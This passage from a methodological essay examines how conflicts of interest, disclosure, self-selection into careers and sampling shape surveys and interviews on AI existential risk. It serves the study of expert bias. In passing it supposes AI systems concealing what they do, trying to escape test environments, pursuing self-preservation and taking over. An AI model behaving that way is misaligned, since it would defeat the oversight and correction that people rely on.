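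A stake first affects which evidence people look for and dwell on. Otzipka and Volbert asked their participants to list the evidence that had most influenced them, and scored each list from −1 (all for the defence) to +1 (all for the alleged victim). The lists from people working for the defence averaged 0.19 lower than those from people working for the victim's lawyer. The difference was only just statistically significant, but it suggests that an expert's side can influence which facts they stress even when it has no clear effect on their final rating. The defence group also rated the case 13 points easier, on a 100-point scale, than the court's group did. The defence group had read a one-sided letter from the lawyer, while the court's letter had given both sides. An interviewee who finds the question of AI risk easy may also have heard a one-sided account of it.

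Experts with a stake may also judge welcome evidence more leniently. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises research in which experts evaluated a police interview with a child. Their evaluations depended partly on who had hired them. This seemed more likely when the interview was not blatantly flawed, since experts on both sides could see obvious faults. Most evidence about future AI systems is likewise open to debate.

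People rarely notice this bias in themselves. After their experiment, Murrie and his co-authors sent the participants their scores and asked who was most vulnerable to it. Pacific Standard reported that public-sector psychologists blamed private practitioners, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed veterans. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, called this a "blind spot". Because of it, asking "Has your job affected your view?" in an interview is nearly useless, since biased and unbiased people will both sincerely answer no.

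*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic experts often propose willpower and introspection as remedies for bias, but neither can correct a bias they can't see. Otzipka and Volbert tested a more formal remedy by having half of their participants use a method from intelligence analysis, in which the analyst lists rival explanations in a grid and marks each piece of evidence as for or against each one. The method made no significant difference to participants' ratings or to the evidence they stressed.

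### The coin-jar experiment

If experts can't remove their own bias, the obvious alternative is to tell the audience about their interests and let it correct for the bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether audiences can do this. The figures below come from Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title, which reports the experiment in full.

The researchers assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Each adviser examined a jar of coins closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value. An estimator read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, and guessed its value. Estimators earned up to $5 for accuracy. Some advisers were also paid for their estimator's accuracy. The others earned more the higher the estimator guessed, up to $5.50 when the guess was more than $5 too high. In half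 of these conflicted pairs, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money. Advisers also gave a private estimate, with a small bonus for accuracy, so the researchers could compare it with the suggestion.

| Average over six jars (true value $18.16) | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
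|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made the advice worse. Conflicted advisers exaggerated by $3.32 over their own private estimates when listeners didn't know about their incentive, and by $7.10 when a note disclosed it. Cain and colleagues proposed two reasons. Advisers who expect listeners to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate, which they called strategic exaggeration. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which they called moral licensing.

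The estimators corrected for some of the extra exaggeration. With disclosure, the average suggestion rose by $4.00 but the average guess rose by only $1.33, so they took off about two-thirds of it. Even the $1.33 rise could be due to chance. But their errors grew significantly, because they didn't know how much to take off and their guesses probably scattered more widely. The average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right, but only by luck. People tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it ended up further away.

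Cain acknowledged this weakness and described a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers kept the same partner for all four rounds and had to write out the disclosure by hand. Their suggestions averaged about $204,600 when they gained from accuracy and disclosed it, $236,100 with an undisclosed conflict and $255,400 with a disclosed one. This time the estimators discounted conflicted advice significantly, which tended to make them more accurate. Cain still reported similar effects on what advisers and estimators earned.

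People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate figures such as the population of the United States, and suggested an answer for each figure that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A reader who learns that an expert puts the chance of extinction at 10%, and then that the expert works for a campaign group, may also find it hard to ignore the 10%.

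### When disclosure helps

Later experimenters found conditions in which disclosure works. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) describes three of these findings. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners learned the true values afterwards and advisers could gain or lose a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when advisers had a professional norm of putting clients first.

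Cain and Banker doubt that these results apply to medicine. In the first two experiments, the advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave a figure outside it, so a listener could be sure that those advisers had lied. Doctors who sincerely overrate a drug give no such proof, and a warning that someone may be biased is much weaker than evidence that they lied last time. The objection is good, but Cain was defending his own experiments against people who had challenged them. The article declares no conflicts of interest, which is normal for a journal that asks mainly about money, but such a declaration can miss a stake like his.

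Sah, Loewenstein and Cain identified a further problem, the burden of disclosure. When an adviser discloses an interest, people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eases when they can decide in private. Readers of a published interview about AI don't face this pressure, but an interviewer might find it rude to question someone further after they have volunteered that they own shares.

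Disclosure laws have had uneven effects. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) cites research on rules that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. The federal law of 2012 had little effect on average payments, and companies ended up paying more to fewer doctors. Publicity did not deter doctors with a large interest, though it may have deterred some with a small one.

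### What a statement of interests should list

A disclosure that covers every possibility is useless. Cain quotes a legal notice from the stockbroker Charles Schwab, which warned that the firm, its employees, its directors or its consultants "may have" positions in the companies it wrote about. Readers could not tell from this whether anyone actually held one. Researchers who interview people about AI risk would do better to ask for specific facts about their stakes, and to collect the same facts from their own team, because interviewers choose the questions and decide which answers to quote.

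| Interest | What each interviewee would state | What the interviewers would state |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Present and past employers, with dates, and any job under discussion | The same, and any past work or friendship with interviewees |
| Shares | Which AI companies, the rough value, and when unvested shares vest | The same |
| Funders | Sources of salary, grants and fees for speaking or making videos | Who paid for the study, and whether they could see or change the questions or the report |
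| Public positions | Earlier estimates of the risk, open letters signed and campaigns joined, with dates | What each of them had said about the risk before the first interview |
| Legal restrictions | Confidentiality or non-disparagement terms, and whether an employer must approve what they say | Any agreement that lets a company or an interviewee block or edit publication |

The entry on public positions is the most contentious. Some journals now ask authors to disclose personal factors of this kind. Cambridge University Press's *Are All Conflicts Alike?* asks whether treating beliefs like money makes financial conflicts seem normal and draws attention away from a preventable cause of bias. That is a good reason to list beliefs and financial interests separately. A researcher can sell shares or refuse a grant, but can hardly stop having an opinion about the danger on request. The dates of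 public positions are still useful, because they show whether the opinion came before the job.

Legal restrictions mostly affect what an interviewee leaves out. Some agreements may forbid people to mention that the agreement exists, so the disclosure form needs an option such as "I cannot answer this". If many former employees of one company choose it, readers will know to be careful when interpreting what those interviewees leave out.

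Researchers should check an interviewee's disclosure statement against the public record where they can. Cain cites a survey in which scientific authors disclosed fewer than 1% of their conflicts. After the Enron scandal, American regulators barred stock analysts from talking to newspapers that failed to print the analysts' conflicts, which made publishers partly responsible for disclosure. An interview study could apply the same principle by printing each person's interests beside their words instead of in an appendix.

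Disclosing interests is harder when interviews are anonymous, since "former head of a safety team, holds shares in OpenAI" might describe only one person. Researchers could instead publish totals, such as how many interviewees own shares, and report whether those people answered differently from the rest. The coin-jar results are also a reason to ask for the risk estimate before asking about interests. An interviewee who has just filled in a form about their shares may expect readers to discount their estimate, or may feel that they have given fair warning. Changing the order would only reduce the problem, because researchers shouldn't hide from participants that the form is coming.

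### What carries over to AI risk

Researchers can measure how a stake shifts expert judgement without knowing the correct answer. Murrie and colleagues did not need to know how dangerous the offenders were, because they had assigned the experts to sides at random. Any systematic difference between the groups had to come from the assignment. Their experiment can't be copied directly in AI, because no researcher can assign people at random to careers at Anthropic, Nvidia or a university. A gap between the views of a company's staff and those of academics could therefore come from the job or from who chose to take it.

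The forensic evidence makes it plausible that honest, trained people shift towards their own side, and that they shift further when the task leaves more to judgement. Estimating the chance of extinction leaves more to judgement than scoring a psychopathy checklist, but the shift may not be larger, because AI experts may have thought about their question for years and must defend their answers to critics. The effect size of 0.85 can't be converted into percentage points to subtract from someone's forecast.

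Readers who learn that an AI company's staff own shares in it may also not know which way to correct, because staff may gain from sounding either alarmed or calm. The advisers in the coin experiment wanted only a high guess. Sah (2012) points out that people who receive advice can also discount it too heavily. The researchers in the coin experiment could measure such mistakes by counting the coins in the jar, but nobody can do the same for a forecast of extinction.

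Disclosure should therefore help most with claims that somebody can soon check. If a company's engineer says that a model will not try to escape its test environment, outsiders may find out within months whether that is true, and the engineer has a reputation to lose. These conditions are close to those in which Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias. A forecast about the next decade is as hard to check as a suggestion about a jar that nobody opens. Even if someone puts the risk at 90% and nothing happens, that single decade doesn't prove them wrong.

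## Why people who work on a risk rate it higher even when nobody exaggerates

The forensic psychologists who would never testify for the prosecution in death penalty cases held different views on capital punishment from their colleagues, whichever lawyer later hired them. Beliefs influence career choices in much the same way. Someone who believes that AI could end humanity has a strong reason to work on preventing it, while people who find the idea silly will usually look for another job. This selection into the field raises the average estimate among specialists even if they all report exactly what they believe and the work never changes their minds.

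### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 AI researchers who have never worked on safety. Of these, 500 put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 1%, 300 put it at 5%, and 200 put it at 30%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each person's chance of moving into safety work equals their risk estimate, so someone at 30% is thirty times as likely to move as someone at 1%.

| Estimate of the risk | Researchers at the start | Join the safety field | Stay outside it |
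|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 5 | 495 |
| 5% | 300 | 15 | 285 |
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |
| Mean estimate | 8% | 23.5% | 6.7% |

Three-quarters of the people in the new field come from the most worried fifth of the original group, and the field's mean estimate is nearly three times the original group's. A journalist who interviewed the 80 people in the field and then the 920 outside it would find a gap of almost 17 percentage points and might well suspect one side of exaggerating, even though everyone answered sincerely.

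For the general rule, call a person's estimate p and write E[ ] for the average over the starting population. If the chance of joining is proportional to p, each person counts towards the field's average with a weight of p. The field's mean is therefore

E[p × p] / E[p] = E[p²] / E[p]

In the example, the field's mean is 0.0188 / 0.08, or 0.235. E[p²] is the square of the population's mean plus the variance, which measures how widely the answers spread. So the field's mean exceeds the population's by the variance divided by the population's mean, here 0.0124 / 0.08, or 15.5 percentage points. Selection has a large effect when a few people are far more worried than the rest, and none when everybody agrees.

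Many people take safety jobs for reasons unrelated to the risk, such as interesting problems or a friend who works there. If half of the field had joined for such reasons, and the other half had joined at rates proportional to their estimates of the risk, the field's mean estimate would be about 15.8%. If only researchers who put the risk at 30% joined, the mean would be 30%.

Someone who knew the exact joining rule could work backwards from the field's answers to the population's mean. Under the proportional rule, that mean is the number of people in the field divided by the sum of 1/p, where p is each person's estimate. For the 80 people above, that is 80 / 1,000, which correctly gives 8%. But if the five members at 1% had answered 0.1% instead, the result would be 1.5%. Because the correction depends almost entirely on a few of the lowest answers, and nobody knows the real joining rule,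 it would be unwise to apply it to a published survey.

The arithmetic also doesn't show how large the risk is. The researchers at 30% may be right, since the starting population's 8% isn't known to be correct. Selection only removes one reason for believing the researchers, which is the assumption that they give higher figures because of something they learned as specialists.

### Selection, learning and conformity

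People who work on a risk may rate it higher because they have learned something about it. A researcher who spends a year testing models might see one conceal what it was doing, and raise her estimate for a reason that outsiders would accept if they had seen it too. In that case, outsiders should move their estimates towards those of the specialists.

Conformity would produce the same rise for a worse reason. A recruit who arrives thinking the risk is 5% joins colleagues who treat 30% as an ordinary estimate. After some months, 5% seems complacent to the recruit, who now sincerely believes the risk is higher without having seen any new evidence.

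A survey that asks specialists and outsiders for their estimates once can't separate selection, learning and conformity, because all three predict the same gap. Researchers need to know what people thought before they joined. If recruits already averaged 23% when they applied, selection explains the gap. If they averaged 8% then and rose later, the gap came from something that happened after they joined, such as learning or conformity. Old emails, essays and application forms are better evidence than asking people years later what they used to think, since people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were.

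A training programme with too many good applicants could draw lots for its last places. The winners and losers would have the same views on average at the start, so any difference between them a few years later would have to come from the programme and what it led to. Some of the losers would enter the field by another route, which would make the effect look smaller than it was.

Learning is harder to separate from conformity. One approach is to ask recruits which evidence changed their minds, then show it to comparable people who have never met the group. If the outsiders change their estimates by about as much, the evidence is probably responsible. Another is to track recruits with the same training who join teams with different average estimates, and see whether each recruit moves towards their own team's average. Such a shift wouldn't prove conformity, because a team also influences which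 evidence its members see. People who leave the field are informative too, because they keep their knowledge but no longer have to face their colleagues.

### Field's survey of AI experts

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared safety researchers with other people in AI. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

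Safety researchers rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated at 1.57 on average, academics at 3.27 and people in industry at 3.57. The groups were closer on whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with averages of 4.71, 3.95 and 3.71. The academics and industry staff mostly thought the subject deserved attention, but they leaned towards thinking that others had overstated the risks.

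Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample. The published percentages match a sample of 86 people, eight of them in safety, but the safety group's averages match only seven. If one of those seven had answered 5 instead of 1, the group's average on the first statement would have been 2.14, still well below the others. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the people who answered, but seven people are very weak evidence about safety researchers in general.

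Most of the seven or eight had also taken part in the same fellowship, ERA in Cambridge, which funded the survey and hosted Field while he ran it. They had chosen to apply, been selected, and then worked among people with similar interests, so all three explanations could apply to each of them.

Field prefers an explanation based on knowledge. He asked participants how well they knew terms from the safety literature, such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, including self-preservation. Most had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, with a correlation of −0.23, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with this research than from disagreement with it.

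A correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI read about it, while a researcher who finds catastrophe implausible has little reason to learn the vocabulary. The few safety researchers, who know the terms well and reject the statement, could alone account for most of a correlation this small. Recalculating it without them would show whether it holds for everyone else.

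The survey also included an experiment, which is a better test of learning. Field assigned participants at random to read one of four passages. Three, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, warned about advanced technology. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no significant difference between the passages. This counts only weakly against the view that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it, or about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

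### Surveys of safety researchers from 2021

Two older surveys show how much risk estimates depend on which specialists a researcher asks. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* (2021), the respondents' median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

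In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people at several of the same organisations. One asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer among the 44 who replied was 30%, three times the figure in the other survey.

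MIRI's staff were far more worried than the other respondents, with a median estimate of 70%, compared with 26% for respondents from OpenAI. At least five of Bensinger's 44 respondents worked at MIRI, compared with perhaps one or two of the 75 in the other survey. But this explains little of the difference between the surveys, because Bensinger's median only falls to 26% without MIRI's staff and the people who named no employer. The wording probably mattered more, since "drastically worse than it could have been" sounds more likely than "existential catastrophe". It is not known whether the surveys attracted different kinds of people.

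The gap between MIRI and OpenAI may have the same explanations as the gap between safety researchers and everyone else. Pessimists may have applied to MIRI because it was pessimistic, or people may have become pessimistic after joining. Clarke and his colleagues also found a smaller gap of this kind within the field. People in government and policy worried somewhat more about war and misuse, and people in technology worried more about failing to make AI systems pursue the right goals.

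*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* noted that the median of 10% was low for people who had dedicated their careers to the problem. If only people who expected a catastrophe had joined the field, the median should have been much higher. Many of them evidently thought a catastrophe was unlikely but saw a chance of one in ten or less as reason enough to work on the problem.

Clarke and his colleagues also asked whether people's views had changed since their first year in the field. Of those who answered, 69% had lowered their estimate for one scenario, in which a single AI system quickly becomes able to take over the world. Pressure to be alarmed would by itself have raised these estimates. But these people may have come to worry more about other scenarios that researchers had described more recently. People are also likely to join a field when they are most worried about its subject, so some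 would become less worried afterwards whatever they learned.

### An audience at Harvard

People who aren't specialists can also select themselves by opinion. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who is MIRI's president. Soares made his case for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised objections for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers 89 people gave in anonymous polls before and after the event.

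Before Soares spoke, the Harvard audience's median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe was in the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered a very similar question from Grace and colleagues with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Part of the difference may come from the passage of time, or from the audience being told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. But an evening talk with that title mostly attracts people who already take the idea seriously.

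What attendees had read beforehand made no detectable difference to their initial estimates. Those who had heard only a little about the arguments gave estimates similar to those of self-described experts. If a researcher polled this audience and reported a median of 50% among "people who follow AI risk", the figure would reflect whatever led them to attend the talk.

After the event the mean was 56.9% and the median had moved up one band, to 60–80%. The median's apparent 20-point jump reflects only the width of the bands. Of the 89 people, 29 gave a higher answer, 6 gave a lower one and 54 didn't change. Among the 15 who had known only a little, nine moved up and none moved down, while among the ten self-described experts, none moved up and two moved down. The average rise of 6 points is small compared with the 34-point gap that already existed between the audience's mean and that of the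 AI researchers in 2023.

The rise could reflect learning, since the newcomers heard new arguments. It could also reflect a wish to agree with the speaker, which anonymous polling reduces but can't remove. Soares also had an interest in the result, because he was the speaker and a co-author of the paper measuring his effect. Kestin and Soares reported that the experts moved slightly in the opposite direction, though two people are too few to establish a trend.

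### Selection in the other direction

Selection also lowers the average among those who stay behind. In the worked example, the 920 researchers who stayed outside the safety field average 6.7%, less than the original 8%, because some of the worried researchers have left. If everyone at 30% refused to build AI at all, the remaining researchers would average only 2.5%. Kestin and Soares raise the possibility that career choice biases the estimates of AI researchers in general downwards. Robert O'Callahan removed one worried opinion from the industry's average when he left Google's chip-design team.

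Experts who examine AI risk and find it unconvincing have little reason to keep working on it. A biologist who spends a month on the question and decides that an AI system could not start a pandemic will probably go back to biology, and may never publish the reasons. A biologist who reaches the opposite conclusion may write papers about it for ten years. Anyone looking for biologists who have worked on AI will find the second biologist far more easily. The published arguments can therefore lean heavily towards concern even if most of the people who considered the question were not persuaded.

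Professional forecasters seem more neutral than specialists, and those who have taken part in forecasting tournaments have tended to be less worried, but selection may account for some of the difference. A forecaster who became convinced that the danger was large might have left to work on AI safety, and would then count as a specialist. Nobody knows how many have done so, but if the number is substantial, their moves lower the forecasters' average and raise the specialists' average.

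In the worked example, no group that anyone could now interview has a mean of 8%. To find such a figure in reality, researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before they choose a field, for instance at the start of a machine learning degree, and then follow those who go into safety, go into industry or leave AI.

### The comparison with philosophers of religion

Philosophers have argued about the same problem in their own discipline. In a 2020 survey of 1,785 philosophers, 19% accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with about 70% of specialists in the philosophy of religion. The gap may exist because the people who know the arguments best find them convincing, or because believers are the people most likely to spend a career on arguments about God.

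One analysis of philosophers' career histories supports the atheist's explanation. Most philosophers of religion were already theists when they began, which is strong evidence of selection. More of them later moved towards atheism or agnosticism than towards theism, but that count doesn't show that studying the arguments weakens belief. If 70 of 100 new specialists are theists and everyone has the same 10% chance of switching sides, on average seven will leave theism and three will adopt it. Researchers have to compare the rate of switching in each group. The same caution applies to AI safety, where the people who join have more room to become less worried than the people who don't.

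Helen De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked academic philosophers of religion what part upbringing and education had played in their work. She gave "a definite yes" to whether such irrelevant factors influence their philosophical views and "a tentative yes" to whether this should worry anyone. Her hesitation seems right, because a religious childhood might give someone a conclusion to defend, but it might also give them the patience to work through an argument that others dismiss quickly. The same could be true of an AI researcher whose friends at university were all worried about extinction.

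The comparison is imperfect because religious belief usually comes with a community and a way of life, and many people acquire it before they can assess the arguments for it. Most AI safety researchers first encountered the subject as adults. Some also expect evidence within their lifetimes that could change their minds.

### The certainty trough

Specialists may also differ from other people in how sure they are. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued that uncertainty about a technology is lowest among people one step away from its development, such as managers or officials who rely on it. The people who develop it know about the awkward test results and the assumptions behind the published figures, but those one step away receive the figures without the doubts. People further away, or committed to a rival technology, are also more uncertain. The title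 refers to the resulting dip in a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology.

If this holds for AI, an engineer who trains models should be less certain of the risk than an investor who puts money into them or a campaigner who reads about them, though any of the three could give the highest estimate. An engineer who thinks the risk is anywhere from 1% to 40% might give 20% when asked for a single figure, and so might a campaigner who would never go below 15%. An interviewer can tell them apart by asking for a range and what would change it.

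Myanna Lahsen challenged MacKenzie's account after observing and interviewing climate modellers. She found that producers and users of the models were hard to separate, because many groups contributed to each model. Modellers were also sometimes worse than certain users at spotting their models' faults. Producers and users are hard to separate in AI too. A safety researcher who tests a model that another team trained is a user of the model but the producer of the test, and may see the model's faults clearly while overlooking the test's.

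O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, conclude from this literature that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. They say the public should therefore be sceptical of anyone assessing a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. That may be good advice, but it needs a separate argument, because someone close to a technology can also have a stake in it, as an engineer with valuable shares in an AI company does.

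O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey reached a much broader group than the safety field. In mid-2024 they collected 4,260 usable responses from people who had published AI-related papers, and only 3% of those who said what worried them most named existential risk. They use this result to argue against the attention that AI safety gives to long-term dangers. It is good evidence that most AI researchers at the time worried more about other things, such as malicious use and misinformation, but it doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

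## Who is invited, who answers, and how far the result could be off

About 96% of the researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited to their survey did not answer it. Katja Grace, who leads a rival survey at the research group AI Impacts, gives this figure in the group's *FAQ* (2025), where she defends her own survey. The missing answers don't bias the results if the researchers who didn't reply had the same worries as those who did. But if people who fear extinction were unusually willing or unwilling to answer, the published percentages are wrong, and even thousands of replies can't correct them.

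Selection into the sample occurs when the people invited, or those who agree to answer, differ in opinion from the group the study is meant to describe. It is separate from selection into the field, which concerns who takes up work on AI risk, but both can affect a survey of safety researchers.

### From a target population to a published percentage

Researchers start with a target population, the group they want to describe, such as everyone who does AI research. No complete list of these people exists, so researchers use a sampling frame, a list of people they can contact. Some of those people don't reply, and others skip questions. AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reported the numbers at each step.

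| Step | Number | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts emailed people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023 | 19,874 | Staff of companies that publish little, and people who entered the field later |
| Replied | 2,052 | People who were busy, uninterested or opposed to the survey |
| Stayed in after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake | 1,580 | Nobody from the target population, if the checks worked |
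| Answered a question about extinction or something similar | 1,489 | People who gave up or skipped the question |

The response rate was about 10%. Removing the 472 respondents who were invited by mistake doesn't necessarily change it, because a similar proportion of those who never replied were probably invited by mistake too. The sampling frame is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know what people at the leading AI companies think. AI Impacts believes that its sample underrepresents them, because these companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues. The survey is therefore poor evidence for or against Samuel Marks's claim that developers at these companies fear extinction.

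Surveys that define "expert" differently can also get different answers. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a comparison of public and practitioner opinion, 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56% of the experts in a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center. The questions and dates differed too, so the definition may explain only part of the gap. But in both surveys the experts were more optimistic than the public, of whom 10% were favourable in the 2026 paper and 17% in the Pew survey.

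### How interviewers find people

Interviewers mostly use purposive sampling, which means choosing people for what they can contribute rather than drawing names at random. This suits questions that few people can answer in detail, such as how AI systems might take over AI research, the subject of *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). An interviewer might choose four optimists and four pessimists to hear the best arguments on each side. It would then be wrong to report as a finding that half of the experts were pessimists, because the interviewer set that proportion.

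Interviewees also choose themselves. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics whether their field should do more research with human participants, such as experiments and interviews. They recruited mainly from one conference, and added people through social media and searches for influential papers. Of the 93 people who completed a survey, 17 also gave an interview, and ten of those 17 already had direct or related experience of such research. Bo and colleagues point out that people who agreed to a further interview were probably already more involved in this kind of work. People who think it is a waste of time would also be less likely to give an unpaid, hour-long interview about it.

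In snowball sampling, researchers ask interviewees whom to approach next. This can reach people who appear on no list, or who would ignore a stranger's email but answer a friend's. But people mostly recommend colleagues they know and respect, and it is easier to respect somebody who agrees with you, so the referrals tend to stay among people who know each other and hold similar views.

Suppose a field consists of two circles of equal size, and nine in ten referrals stay within the referrer's circle. An interviewer starts with two people from the same circle, and each interviewee recommends two more.

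| Round | Interviews | Expected share from the starting circle |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 100% |
| First referrals | 4 | 90% |
| Second referrals | 8 | 82% |
| Third referrals | 16 | 76% |

After 30 interviews, about 24 interviewees come from the circle where the interviewer started, which contains only half of the field. The imbalance shrinks with every round, but interviewers usually run out of time or money before it disappears. Starting with people from both circles would help much more than adding another round.

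People in the same circle also give the interviewer less independent information. If n people come from circles of m people each, and ρ is the correlation between the opinions of two people in the same circle, then for estimating an average they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

people chosen independently. With 20 interviewees from four circles of five and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 20 / 3, or about seven people. The formula allows only for chance, and doesn't correct for circles that the interviewer never reached.

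The same caution applies to the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, summarised in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. The most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at one university, Chalmers in Gothenburg. They may have reached their views separately, but three colleagues are weaker evidence of what Nordic experts think than three strangers from different countries would be. Another group said that too little was known to estimate the risk at all. That is a definite opinion, but an average of the numerical answers would leave it out.

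A questionnaire that spreads through friends and colleagues can be biased in the same way as a snowball sample. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) began as a survey of mathematics graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before its organisers sought a larger audience. They say their own biases might have affected which groups they contacted, and call the result an informal temperature check.

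### McLean's 17 interviews

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what their field should do about it. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) says he looked for a range of opinions and backgrounds, for seniority, and for people he could easily track down. Nobody had a known chance of being picked, so this was a purposive sample limited by convenience, although he calls the selection "pseudo-random".

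Nobody from MIRI took part, because the staff McLean approached were unavailable. In Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, MIRI's staff had been far more pessimistic than respondents from other organisations, so their absence probably made the field look less worried than it was. It weakened the answers to McLean's question about the safety movement's mistakes even more, because many interviewees criticised MIRI and he had nobody to give its side. Many participants also commented on early drafts, so the critics could correct how he presented their views, while the people they criticised hadn't taken part.

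A reader made a broader objection in *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, a discussion of the project on the forum LessWrong. The reader thought that the vast majority of the 17 worked for leading AI companies or Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, or were its grantees and close allies. The reader argued that people in this cluster are generally more optimistic, and have more faith in technical solutions, than those at MIRI and several other safety groups. Another reader answered that McLean had openly said the sample might not be representative.

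That reply clears McLean of misleading anyone, but readers who want to use his results also need to know which way his sample is likely to lean. If the objector is right about the cluster, his interviewees may have been more optimistic than the safety movement. They were probably more pessimistic than AI researchers in general, because McLean says that everyone he asked was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk.

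The objector also conceded that ties to Open Philanthropy can vary widely in strength. One researcher might get 5% of their money from it, while another gets nearly all their money from it and shares an office with its staff. Counting both as grantees would exaggerate how much the sample depended on one funder. Asking each interviewee roughly what share of their income came from each source would have settled much of the argument. McLean's own project received money from FAR AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research.

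Another commenter disliked the idea of a representative sample here, and thought that such projects should use editorial judgement and say so. This is sensible for interviews that aim to collect arguments. It becomes a problem only when readers turn the counts into percentages, which McLean discouraged. Seven of his 17 interviewees accepted, to some degree, the story in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly disagreed. McLean warned that the other eight were not necessarily opponents, because he didn't cover every topic in every interview. So the share who accepted the story could be anything from 41%, if none of those eight did, to 88%, if all of them did. This range doesn't account for the views of people he didn't interview.

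### Palisade's unpublished interviews

Palisade Research, the nonprofit whose interviewees are mostly former employees of AI companies, had recorded 22 conversations for its 2026 series and published 12 when the press reported on it. The other ten might have been waiting for an editor. Some interviewees might also have withdrawn, or Palisade might have released the most striking conversations first. What viewers learn from the series depends heavily on which of these happened.

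Suppose 11 of the 12 published interviewees feared a catastrophe. The share among all 22 could then be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on the views of the ten whose interviews were not published. Releasing every interview would remove this uncertainty, but viewers would still not know whom Palisade had approached, who had refused, or how many current employees had wanted to speak but lacked permission.

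Mary Phuong, one of the interviewees, told viewers without being asked that they should be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her. Her disclosure is more specific than most, but it concerns a possible bias in her own testimony. Viewers can't use it to work out what her colleagues who weren't interviewed think.

### What AI Impacts found

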